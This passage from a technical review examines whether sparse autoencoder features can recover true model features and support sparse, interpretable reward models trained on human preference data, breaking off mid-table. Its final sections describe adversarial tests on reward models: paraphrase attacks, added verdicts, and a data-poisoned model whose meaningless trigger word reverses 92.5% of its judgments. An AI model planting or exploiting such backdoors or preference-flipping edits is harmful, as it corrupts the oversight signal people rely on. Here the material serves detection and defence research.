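Any three of these directions are independent, but all four are not, so the spark is 4. That guarantees a unique code if each response has one active feature, but with two active features the spark would have to be at least 5. For example, the vector (1, 1, 0) is "correct" plus "long", but it is also "confident" plus 1.73 times "polite". Both codes use two features and reconstruct the vector exactly, yet a reward for correctness would give the response one point under the first code and none under the second. An ℓ1 penalty would select the first code because its activations add up to 2 instead of 2.73, even if the response were actually confident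 and polite rather than correct and long.

An SAE also has to learn the dictionary. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies a theorem to this problem. If two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition and exactly reconstruct the same sufficiently varied data with k active features per input, they are identical up to order and scale. The sample size in the theorem is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary. That is 940,800 inputs for 3 active features out of 16, and a number with more than 300 digits for 80 out of 4,096.

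Training can succeed with much less data than the theorem requires. In a simulation with 16 features, 3 of them active, and 50,000 inputs, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Standard SAEs scored 0.63. But the theorem also requires zero reconstruction error, which SAEs trained on language models don't achieve.

### Recovery when features are extremely rare

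Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE recovers a model's true features if almost every input has at most one active feature, and that it generally fails otherwise. They assume that features are independent and that the model stores more of them than it has dimensions (superposition).

One of their examples stores three features in two dimensions. Suppose politeness has its own dimension, while correctness and humour point in opposite directions along the other. A response with politeness 0.5, correctness 1.0 and humour 0.8 then has activations (0.5, 0.2), because humour cancels most of correctness. The SAE outputs politeness 0.5, correctness 0.2 and humour 0. This reconstructs the activations exactly, so the loss is zero even though two of the three values are wrong. No other encoder could do better, because the activations contain only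 the difference between correctness and humour.

When only one feature is active, there is nothing to cancel. If features are independent and individually rare, inputs must average only about 0.15 active features for 99% of them to have at most one. With an average of five, 96% of inputs have two or more. A single response can be correct, polite, long and formatted as a list, and some of these properties tend to occur together. Responses therefore probably violate both the extreme sparsity and the independence that the theorem assumes. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that mix more features, and report that this produces more interpretable features.

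*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) presents a different training method, with a guarantee that doesn't require the same extreme condition. Each SAE unit has a bias, a threshold that its input must pass before the unit becomes active. The algorithm keeps adjusting the biases to control how often units are active, instead of adding a penalty. Chen and colleagues prove that it recovers every feature if the activations are sparse sums of features with non-negative coefficients and meet some further conditions. A practical version learned more consistent features than the benchmark methods on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

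All these theorems assume that activations are weighted sums of feature directions. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives evidence that networks don't always treat directions this way. Hewitt trained a single vector that made a language model do a different task at each of four strengths when added to its activations. If a direction stood for one feature, adding more of it should only have strengthened that feature. He also found two vectors that each produced one task but together produced an unrelated third. These results show that reading activations as sums of features can fail badly. However, Hewitt optimised the vectors to have such effects, so they don't show that ordinary features behave like this, and he accepts that linear methods often work well.

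Another common simplification is to ignore dependencies between features. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) models each feature as depending on features of earlier words and on other features of the same word. It proves that the features can be identified if these dependencies are sparse and vary enough. The method also assumes an invertible linear map from features to activations, so there can't be more features than activation dimensions, which rules out the large dictionaries that make SAEs attractive.

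### When a specific feature absorbs a general one

Many properties of text form hierarchies. For example, a wrong date is a factual error, so a "wrong date" feature should be active only when a "factual error" feature is. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) studies optimal dictionaries without assuming that the data are sparse sums. He shows that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another is, so it can't represent this hierarchy faithfully.

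Suppose the model represents a factual error by the direction e and adds a perpendicular direction d if the error is a wrong date. A faithful dictionary contains e and d, and its code for a wrong date is (1, 1), with an ℓ1 sum of 2. Another dictionary contains e and (e + d)/1.41, and its code for a wrong date is (0, 1.41), with a sum of 1.41. Both reconstruct every response exactly, so the ℓ1 penalty favors the second. In that dictionary, the "factual error" feature does not activate on wrong dates, because the wrong-date feature has absorbed e.

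The sparser code makes the reward less sparse. Suppose people subtract one point for any factual error.

| Dictionary | Weight on "factual error" | Weight on "wrong date" | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| With absorption | −1 | −0.71 | 1.71 |

A reward limited to one feature would have to ignore either wrong dates or all the other errors. If ten specific kinds of error were absorbed in the same way, the correct reward would need eleven weights with a sum of about 8.1, and a shortcut such as length would have a smaller sparsity penalty. Sparse codes can therefore make the correct reward's weights less sparse.

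In feature splitting, the general feature disappears. Dorrell gives the example of base64, a way of writing data as text. A small SAE may have one feature for it, while a larger one has separate features for its letters, its digits and encoded ASCII characters. In his analysis, widening the dictionary keeps dividing the categories until every distinct direction in the data has its own feature. He also found that real SAEs met his conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data but failed them increasingly on datasets less like it. The features of an SAE trained on ordinary responses may therefore not suit the unusual responses a language model produces when it is optimised against the reward.

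One response to these problems is a nested dictionary, or Matryoshka SAE. During training, a first group of features, for instance the first few hundred, must sometimes reconstruct the activations without the rest. Suppose this group includes "factual error" but not "wrong date". If "factual error" does not activate on wrong dates, the group's reconstruction gets worse, because no other feature is available to represent them. The method is meant to place general features such as "punctuation mark" before specific ones such as "comma".

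### Testing for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about large dictionaries. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of atomic features, with at most K active in any input, and that all combinations of K features occur in sufficiently varied amounts. From this, they prove that a smaller dictionary can describe the same representations exactly only if it uses at least 2K features for some input.

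Their illustration is someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space at first, but describing a tree in a field then requires a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better only if the two sometimes occur apart. Preference data could easily lack some combinations, such as long answers with no detail.

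Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every atomic feature recovers the most common ones if its limit on active features is suitable and the features sometimes occur without each other. They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two text embedding models.

- About 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,096 had matches in all five larger sizes.
- SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. Principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't use sparsity, mostly shared none and never more than 15%.
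- In hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best in one of the two largest sizes. Some general features disappeared as the SAEs grew and then returned.

The last result seems to conflict with Dorrell's prediction of endless splitting, perhaps because the objectives differ. Dorrell's penalty grows with total activation, so merging a general feature with a specific one always lowers it. The theory of Peng and colleagues limits only the number of active features, so there is less reason to merge two features when both fit within the limit.

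Their results are good evidence that SAE features aren't arbitrary, but a feature can persist across dictionary sizes without being atomic. The theory also predicts that small dictionaries will contain whatever is most common in the text, which may not be what matters most to people. The SAE that Movva and colleagues used on preference data had only 32 features. Formatting varies in nearly every pair of responses, while a particular kind of reasoning error may be rare, so a dictionary that small is more likely to include formatting than the error.

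### Different runs, different features

SAEs of the same kind, trained on the same data, can learn different features if their random starting weights differ. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which separate runs of standard SAEs shared as few as 30% of their features. If a sparse reward selects a "clear explanation" feature from one run and the next run has no such feature, the feature could be an accident of training.

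Song and colleagues measure consistency by matching the features of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairs that maximise the total similarity of their directions. The average similarity was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations, and features with more similar directions also had descriptions with more similar meanings. That average could mean that most features are identical and a minority are unrelated, or that nearly all of them differ somewhat. The first case would be much better for a developer whose reward uses only common features.

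Researchers disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues favour TopK over standard SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty, whereas Chen and colleagues rate the ℓ1 method as consistent and TopK as inconsistent. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the data matter a lot. They simulated 100 features in 80 dimensions, with 5 active per input, and made the most common feature about 250 times as likely to be drawn as the rarest. The table gives average similarities after matching.

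| Type of SAE | Between two runs | With the true features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Nested, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Nested, random groups | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

TopK scored far lower here than the 0.97 it achieved with 16 equally common features. Frequencies in language are very unequal, so the harder simulation is probably closer to real data. The ordinary SAEs also resembled each other more than they resembled the true features, so agreement between runs can overstate how well SAEs recover those features.

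Wang and colleagues extend the nested design with their ordered SAE, which gives every feature a fixed place in the list instead of assigning it to a group. They prove that minimising its loss recovers the true features in order of frequency if the spark condition holds and the codes are non-negative. On activations from the language model Gemma-2 2B, roughly the first thousand of 4,096 features were more consistent than in nested SAEs, but average consistency across all features was lower. The ordered SAE could still suit a reward that needs only a few prominent features.

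*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two encoders can share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well while activating different features for the same input. With the dictionary in the first table, one encoder could represent an input as "correct and long" and another could represent it as "confident and polite". A reward head receives the feature activations, not the dictionary directions, so its scores would differ between the two encoders.

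To get nearly unique codes, Nelson and colleagues require the dictionary to preserve lengths approximately:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

where D is the dictionary and δ should be small. Checking this for every sparse code z is infeasible, so they check only codes that combine the active features of two inputs that actually occur. If both "correct and long" and "confident and polite" responses occur, the check includes the code (1, 1, −1, −1.73). Its squared length is 6, but it decodes to zero, so the dictionary fails.

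The guarantee also requires low reconstruction error, dense sampling of the data and enough variety in which features occur together. It doesn't hold if two features always appear together, as headings and bullet points might in responses from a single language model. Nelson and colleagues changed the standard TopK design, for instance by allowing negative activations so that a feature and its opposite don't need separate directions. Their identifiable SAEs were more stable than ordinary TopK SAEs and had lower reconstruction error. They define "identifiable" to mean that separate runs agree, which is necessary but not sufficient for recovering the true features.

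### Setting the wrong sparsity level

Limiting how many features can be active at once can itself make an SAE learn mixed features. Suppose 20% of responses are correct but short, 20% are long but wrong, and 60% are both correct and long. The model represents correctness and length as perpendicular vectors of equal size. An SAE with two features that can both be active at once could keep correctness and length separate and reconstruct every representation.

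If only one feature can be active at a time, separate features for correctness and length can represent only one of the two properties in the 60% of responses that have both, and the average squared error is 0.60. Replacing the length feature with one for "correct and long" reduces the error to 0.10. The new feature has an activation of 1.41 on long correct responses and 0.71 on long wrong ones. A reward proportional to this activation would give a long wrong answer half as much as a long correct one, even though the model represented the two properties separately.

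The limit on how many features can be active can also be too high. Once it equals the number of dimensions, and if activations can be negative, any set of that many independent directions can reconstruct every vector, so sparsity no longer favours the original features over rotated ones. Peng and colleagues found in simulations that the limit has to be appropriate, though there is some flexibility. Reconstruction error is a poor guide for choosing it, because a higher limit makes reconstruction easier whether or not the features are right.

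### Sparse probes and simple baselines

If SAE features were close to the properties people care about, a classifier that uses a few of them should learn those properties easily. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task they trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations. The SAE probes closely resemble a sparse reward head. They used logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty to combine the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes.

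The comparison imitated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Without SAEs, the choice was among five standard methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations. When SAE probes were added, they scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. Adding them also brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. SAEs that allowed more active features produced better probes, so the sparsest codes appear to have lost useful information.

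Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the test data in eight tasks, for instance by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on the raw activations generally held up better than the SAE probe. In one task, an SAE probe trained to detect the phrase "living room" was tested in another language. One of the probe's eight features was for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that another language model ranked as most relevant improved accuracy on the changed data in this task and one other, but a third task needed all eight.

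These results count against the hope that a few SAE features will automatically carry over to new data better than dense activations. The features may still be useful for interpretation, since the irrelevant feature in the "living room" probe was easy to name. However, Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to match several of the SAEs' apparent advantages, including finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data.

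### Neurons as an alternative

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are cleaner than they seemed. The neurons in these studies are the hidden units of a language model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each word position separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that these neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. Neurons are also already part of the model, so their identity doesn't depend on the random seed of a second network.

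Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still add the same thing for different reasons. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

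Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from a larger Qwen model at each step, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

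"Sparse" here still means many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each word or word fragment to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This doesn't contradict the estimate that most neurons have one main function, but it makes a complete explanation of even one response very long.

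Even if each MLP neuron represented a single feature, the inputs to a reward head might not. A standard reward head reads the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects this stream to store extra features in overlapping directions even if the neurons do not. A developer could instead connect the reward head directly to the neurons, but would then have hundreds of thousands of candidate features, and formatting and correctness could still occur together.

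### What perfect recovery would provide

Even if an SAE recovered every feature of a pretrained model exactly, it couldn't show why people chose one response over another. Its loss contains no preference judgments, so reversing every judgment in the dataset would leave the dictionary unchanged.

Training the SAE on a finished reward model's activations would make the dictionary depend on the judgments, because preference training changes those activations. But that training responds to whatever predicts the choices, whether or not it caused them. In the earlier example, headings always came with better reasoning, so even an exact description of the reward model can't show which of the two caused the choices.

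SAE training also favors features that account for much of the variation in the activations. A property that changes the activations only slightly can be missing from the dictionary even if it decides many judgments, and a property the model never represents can't be in the dictionary. Length, headings and polite phrases may be easy to represent. A perfect SAE would give each of them its own feature if the model represents them separately, which would help a developer edit or remove them. It would also let a sparse reward use any of these shortcuts with a single nonzero weight.

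## Which few features predict human choices, and do they cause them?

Movva and colleagues measured how much of people's choices a small set of SAE features can predict. They used seven public datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Another was Community Alignment, in which people from five countries chose among four answers that a single model wrote to reflect diverse values. They analysed each dataset in three steps:

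1. An embedding model converted each response into 1,536 numbers. They subtracted one response's numbers from the other's and trained an SAE on the differences. It had 32 features, about four of them active for an average pair. A positive value for "uses emojis" means that response A uses more of them, and a negative value means that response B does.
2. A language model read five pairs with large values of a feature and described how the responses differed. Another model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discarded any feature whose description didn't match the SAE's values.
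3. For each remaining feature, a logistic regression estimated how strongly it predicts people's choices, controlling for the difference in word count.

### How well the features predict

Movva and colleagues compared the features with a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a model gives response A a higher probability of winning in a pair that A won than in a pair that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5. The SAE features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. They calculate that the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% in Chatbot Arena but only 30% in HH-RLHF.

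A linear classifier using all 1,536 numbers achieved 77%, so most of the shortfall arose before the SAE reduced those numbers to 32 features.

The number of features that predict choices seems to vary by dataset. In Chatbot Arena, 7 of the 22 features with reliable descriptions predicted choices significantly, compared with 29 of 31 in Community Alignment. Sample size may explain part of this difference, because Community Alignment is the largest dataset, which makes weak effects easier to detect.

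Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the four active features for each pair, and 60.4% mentioned at least one of them, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The SAE did not use the explanations, so this is good evidence that it found properties people mention when explaining their choices. It is weaker evidence about causes, because people can be wrong about their reasons. The comparison also ignored direction, so an explanation that praised a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI".

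The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, so correctness was unlikely to appear as a feature. Its absence from the results doesn't mean that people ignore it.

### Sorting the features

The table shows some of the strongest associations. The third column is the average change in a response's predicted win rate when it has more of the feature than its rival, at equal length.

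| Feature | Dataset | Change in win rate | Provisional status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement | PRISM | +44% | Wanted driver |
| Concrete, practical suggestions | Community Alignment | +36% | Wanted driver |
| Complying with violent or illegal requests | HH-RLHF | −14% | Wanted driver (people prefer refusal) |
| Headings, lists and bold type | Chatbot Arena | +19% | Unwanted driver |
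| Prose instead of lists | Community Alignment | −48% | Unwanted driver |
| Refusing the request | Chatbot Arena | −31% | Unwanted driver |
| Emphasis on sustainability | Community Alignment | −34% | Unknown |
| No emphasis on technological solutions | Community Alignment | +19% | Unknown |

The last column also depends on what a developer would want and, for formatting, on experiments with edited responses. It seems safe to assume that people react to a refusal, since it withholds everything they asked for. The Chatbot Arena preference is classed as unwanted because Movva and colleagues found that the feature's largest values came from pairs in which one model refused a toxic request and the other complied.

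The sustainability result shows why it is unknown whether some features cause human choices. Three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain why they rejected answers that mention sustainability. These answers often raised it where it was irrelevant, for instance in reply to a beginner who wanted to build a website. The cause could be irrelevance, with sustainability as its most common form in this dataset. A reward model that learned to penalise sustainability itself would also do so in answers about recycling, where the topic is relevant.

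Movva and colleagues caution that "we cannot be sure if these features causally affect human preference", and adding control variables doesn't remove the uncertainty. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed formatting in votes from Compar:IA, a French site similar to Chatbot Arena, and accounted for which model wrote each answer. That removes stable differences between models, but a model may still format its better answers more carefully. The study concludes that finding out whether voters respond to the formatting or to the better content requires an experiment that varies presentation while keeping the content fixed.

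### Preferences that reverse

To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues used a language model to check for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, which PRISM participants disliked more than any other feature.

These reversals don't prove that people have different tastes, because the prompts and available answers differ too. PRISM participants often discussed abortion or religion, and a joke that suits a casual question may be offensive in those conversations.

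The reversals are also a problem for methods that keep only invariant features. HH-RLHF annotators tended to prefer refusals of violent or illegal requests, while Chatbot Arena voters tended to prefer answers that complied with toxic requests. A method that required the same relationship in both datasets could discard refusal of harmful requests, a feature most developers want to reward.

### Relabelling the refusals

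Movva and colleagues then swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the Chatbot Arena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature. A reward model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on the safety questions of a standard benchmark, RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. After 1,000 swaps, the score was 46.2%, while performance on the benchmark's other subjects stayed within the margin of error.

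This is causal evidence about training, since changing the labels changed the reward model. It shows that one SAE feature can locate labels that make a reward model unsafe. But nobody judged an edited response, so the evidence doesn't show why visitors voted as they did. The new labels also record what a developer wants instead of what those visitors chose.

The same swaps changed the Chatbot Arena ratings of 16 of 30 language models by at least 50 points. A 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons.

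### Making answers sound more confident

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language, then asked new groups of people to judge the responses. Crowdworkers marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The table gives the share of outputs with a factual error, excluding refusals.

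| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in authoritative answers about twice as often as in cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported errors in them less than a third as often. The researchers' sample was small, so their percentages are rough, but they differ greatly from the crowdworkers'. A confident tone makes people overestimate accuracy. This makes it harder to separate wanted from unwanted drivers, because a feature that perfectly matched what raters consider accurate would partly reflect confidence.

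The experiment is less conclusive about overall preference. People's ratings of assertiveness correlated with their ratings of quality (0.68), and the cautious answers received the lowest scores. But the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so some of the low scores must reflect refusals.

Hosking and colleagues also fitted a lasso to predict overall scores from ten kinds of error in a separate set of outputs. It kept six, with the largest weight on refusal and a much smaller one on factual errors. The four it dropped were the rarest, each occurring in less than 1% of outputs. The researchers expected two of these, harmful content and bad grammar, to matter in general.

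The penalty explains how this can happen. The lasso keeps an error that is unrelated to the others only if

β·q(1 − q) > 0.01,

where β is the number of points the error costs, q is the share of outputs that contain it and 0.01 is the strength of their penalty. An error in 0.5% of outputs would have to cost more than two points on a five-point scale. A sparse list of what drives judgments can therefore leave out something people care about strongly because it seldom occurs.

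### Cues that move people and cues that move models

The table compares people with the reward models that stand in for them, using the edited pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues. It shows how often each group chose the version with the exaggerated feature. The reward model figures are averages over four models.

| Exaggerated feature | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | about 90% | 89.5% |
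| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

About 90 pairs per feature had a clear majority among the three raters, so the margin of error on the human percentages is roughly 10 points or less. People and reward models favored lists equally. Reward models also favored extra length, which people disliked. On average, reward models showed almost no preference for or against jargon, while people clearly disliked it.

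For flattery, people and reward models both chose the more agreeable version about half the time. Three general-purpose language models used as judges, including GPT-4o, chose it 75% to 85% of the time. Disagreement was among the largest for vague answers, where the reward models differed from the human majority on more than half of the pairs. However, the researchers themselves judged the vague answers, which required specialist knowledge, so this result is weaker evidence about ordinary users.

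In these results, jargon affects human choices in the opposite direction from its correlation with them. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one response had any jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. But in the edited pairs, adding jargon made people much less likely to choose a response. A sparse regression on the training data could therefore select the right feature and give it the wrong sign.

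The length experiment shows only that people dislike padding, since the instruction was to make an answer longer and change nothing else. In the paper's example, the longer version also has more complicated vocabulary. People may still like answers that are longer because they contain more information.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used edits to correct the reward models. They added the unwanted feature to rejected answers and trained the models to keep preferring the original winner. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together lowered the models' preference for longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2%, and for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%. It also lowered their RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

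The same treatment for lists made the reward models slightly worse at predicting people's choices. They disagreed with people on 17.3% of pairs, up from 12.6%. The increase is within the margin of error, but it is what one would expect from penalising a feature that people like. A developer who doesn't want lists to influence the reward might accept the lower accuracy.

Most of these edits concern features that developers don't want to reward, but *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied quality. It used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. When practising lawyers compared two versions, their choices agreed with the intended order 66.9% of the time. When lawyers scored each version against a detailed list of criteria, their scores agreed with that order 54.2% of the time. Experts' choices therefore respond to quality, but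 the experiment changed many properties at once and can't isolate the effect of any one. The weaker result for itemised criteria is a reason to doubt that a list of named features will capture everything experts value.

### Do annotators differ enough?

The identifiability theorem of Ng and colleagues requires annotators who rely on different features, and its Corollary 1 assumes that all annotators share the wanted drivers but that no unwanted driver is common to all of them.

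Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's effect varies among Community Alignment annotators. Each effect in the table is the change in the log-odds of winning when a feature rises by one standard deviation. The last two columns assume, as their model does, that effects are normally distributed across annotators. "Nearly indifferent" means an effect within 0.1 of zero.

| Feature | Average effect | Spread (standard deviation) | Opposite preference | Nearly indifferent |
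|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% | 13% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% | 16% |
| Concrete, practical suggestions | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% | 8% |

Annotators disagree most about prose versus lists, and even there a large majority prefers lists. They differ mainly in how strongly they react to features, but the theorem requires them to differ in which features they use.

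Under a normal distribution, nobody has an effect of exactly zero. Taken literally, this means everyone uses both lists and practical suggestions, so the shared features include an unwanted driver. If nearly indifferent people count as ignoring a feature, there is a 43% chance that ten random annotators all use practical suggestions and a 25% chance that they all use lists. With 50 annotators, both chances are below 2%. Neither definition of using a feature cleanly separates the wanted driver from the unwanted one.

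Eldagla and colleagues looked for individual differences without naming features in advance. Their method, reward basis decomposition, splits each user's weights into a population average and a personal deviation. They fitted the model to 200 Community Alignment users, with a median of 225 pairs each. Setting every personal deviation to zero then changed accuracy on new pairs by less than 0.1 percentage points. The deviations did not help for users with more than 200 pairs either, and for new users the population average always predicted at least as well as a personalised reward.

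The method can find differences when they are large. When the researchers planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with the same amount of data per user. They caution that the method could have missed weaker preferences or preferences encoded differently. Even in synthetic data with distinct users, it matched only about half of the users to their own preferences.

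Movva and colleagues did find a benefit in the same dataset when they personalised only the weight on prose versus lists. Using up to 16 conversations per person, they raised AUC on new conversations by as much as 1.1%. The two studies used different users and measures, but a plausible explanation for the different results is that estimating one well-chosen weight takes far less data than estimating a whole personal direction. If so, sparse features help reveal differences between people that a dense method misses.

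Eldagla and colleagues also split 941 users into two halves and fitted a population reward to each. The two rewards' scores had a correlation of 0.92, and the rewards predicted equally well. But as directions in the reward model's 4,096-dimensional space, they had a similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means identical. More than one direction can evidently summarise what the population likes, so the shared features themselves may not be identifiable.

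### Is a taste for length universal?

The evidence is mixed on whether people prefer longer answers. If nearly everyone did, any method that keeps shared features would keep length. In Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that word count alone predicted 50.8% of choices, barely better than chance. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive.

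*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 PRISM participants who rated 29,347 responses. People differed consistently in how much weight they gave to length. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Those who asked for longer answers gave it more weight. Stated priorities such as factuality or creativity didn't predict this weight.

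These differences are real but hard to use. Chen and colleagues had a median of six conversations per person, too few to estimate individual weights well. Personal information improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of the whole group. *PRISM-X* (2026) re-recruited 530 of the participants two years later and likewise found that fine-tuning on one person's preferences adds little to fine-tuning on everyone's. The theorem assumes unlimited data per annotator, which existing datasets are very far from providing.

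Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters also disagreed more about length than about any other feature. Their agreement scores imply that all three raters chose the same response in about 16% of the length pairs, compared with 42% of the list pairs. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, since each person judged at most three pairs.

Length therefore seems to vary enough between people that a method based on shared features has some chance of removing it, given much more data per person. Lists would be harder to remove. People chose them in about 90% of edited pairs, and most Community Alignment annotators appear to like them, so such a method would probably treat list formatting as part of a good answer.

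## Are shortcuts concentrated or spread out inside reward models?

The effect of a sparsity penalty on a shortcut depends on how many features carry the shortcut. Suppose a shortcut moves a reward model's scores by half a point (one standard deviation), either through one feature or through several equal, uncorrelated ones. In a linear regression, the lasso with λ = 0.1 lowers each weight by 0.1, stopping at zero.

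| Features carrying the shortcut | Weight of each, no penalty | Weight of each, with penalty | Influence left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 37% |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |

The sparsity penalty keeps most of a shortcut that is concentrated in a few features and removes one that is spread across many. It has the same effect on the drivers we want to keep, which is why it kept more of the cue than of the nine separate drivers in the earlier example. Researchers test whether shortcuts are usually concentrated by suppressing a few features inside a trained reward model and measuring how much of a shortcut's effect disappears.

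In 2024, researchers trained SAEs on six layers of a reward model with about seven billion parameters, which had been trained on HH-RLHF. They then removed features one at a time to see which changed the scores most. Many of the features they examined were superficial. Web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know" lowered the score, while an exchange of thanks or telling the user "you're right" raised it.

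The researchers checked these features by editing answers. Adding thanks to a sentence about the capital of France raised its score, and removing four features cancelled all of the gain for one wording but only part of it for another. Removing three features for "you're right" also left some of the gain, and removing the top five for web addresses didn't close the gap in score. Even stock phrases seemed to affect the score through more than a few features. The researchers had searched only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, which probably favoured strong features over weak ones.

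### Changes that reverse a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests newer reward models with three kinds of change that are meant to leave the better answer better:

- Paraphrase: GPT-4o rewrites the words that affect each answer's score most, and repeats this until the reward model's preference reverses.
- Added verdict: the better answer gets a sentence warning readers about it, and the worse answer gets an endorsement.
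- Backdoor: the prompt gets a meaningless trigger word. This works on a model whose training data someone has corrupted so that the word reverses its preferences.

The paper assumes that none of the changes would alter people's preferences. This is less certain for the added verdicts, because a reader might take a warning seriously.

Two of the four reward models, Skywork-Llama and Skywork-Qwen, are among the best open ones. The other two are Beaver-7B, which was trained for safety, and a model deliberately poisoned with a backdoor. Paraphrasing reversed 41% of the HH-RLHF judgments that Skywork-Llama had got right, and the backdoor reversed 92.5% of those the poisoned model had got right.

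The researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 features on a middle layer of each model. They then used a small classifier to tell changed pairs from unchanged ones, based on the differences between the two answers' features. For paraphrases on Skywork-Llama, the classifier was right 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% for one that used the raw activations, barely better than guessing. For added verdicts, the figures were 93.9% and 68.9%.

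An SAE computes its features from the activations, so it can't add information to them. But it applies a threshold at every word before the researchers average the features over the response, which may preserve brief, strong signals that averaging the raw activations would hide. Some of the classifier's success probably came from recognising GPT-4o's style, because accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead. Detecting a change also doesn't show which features reversed the preference.

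### Suppressing 200 features

The researchers looked for the responsible features by ranking features by how much their average activation rose after a change. They reduced the top 200, about 1% of the dictionary, almost to zero. As a control, they did the same with 200 random features in the poisoned model. The table shows the share of the poisoned model's reversed preferences that each intervention restored on HH-RLHF.

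| Change | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 95.1% | 14.1% |
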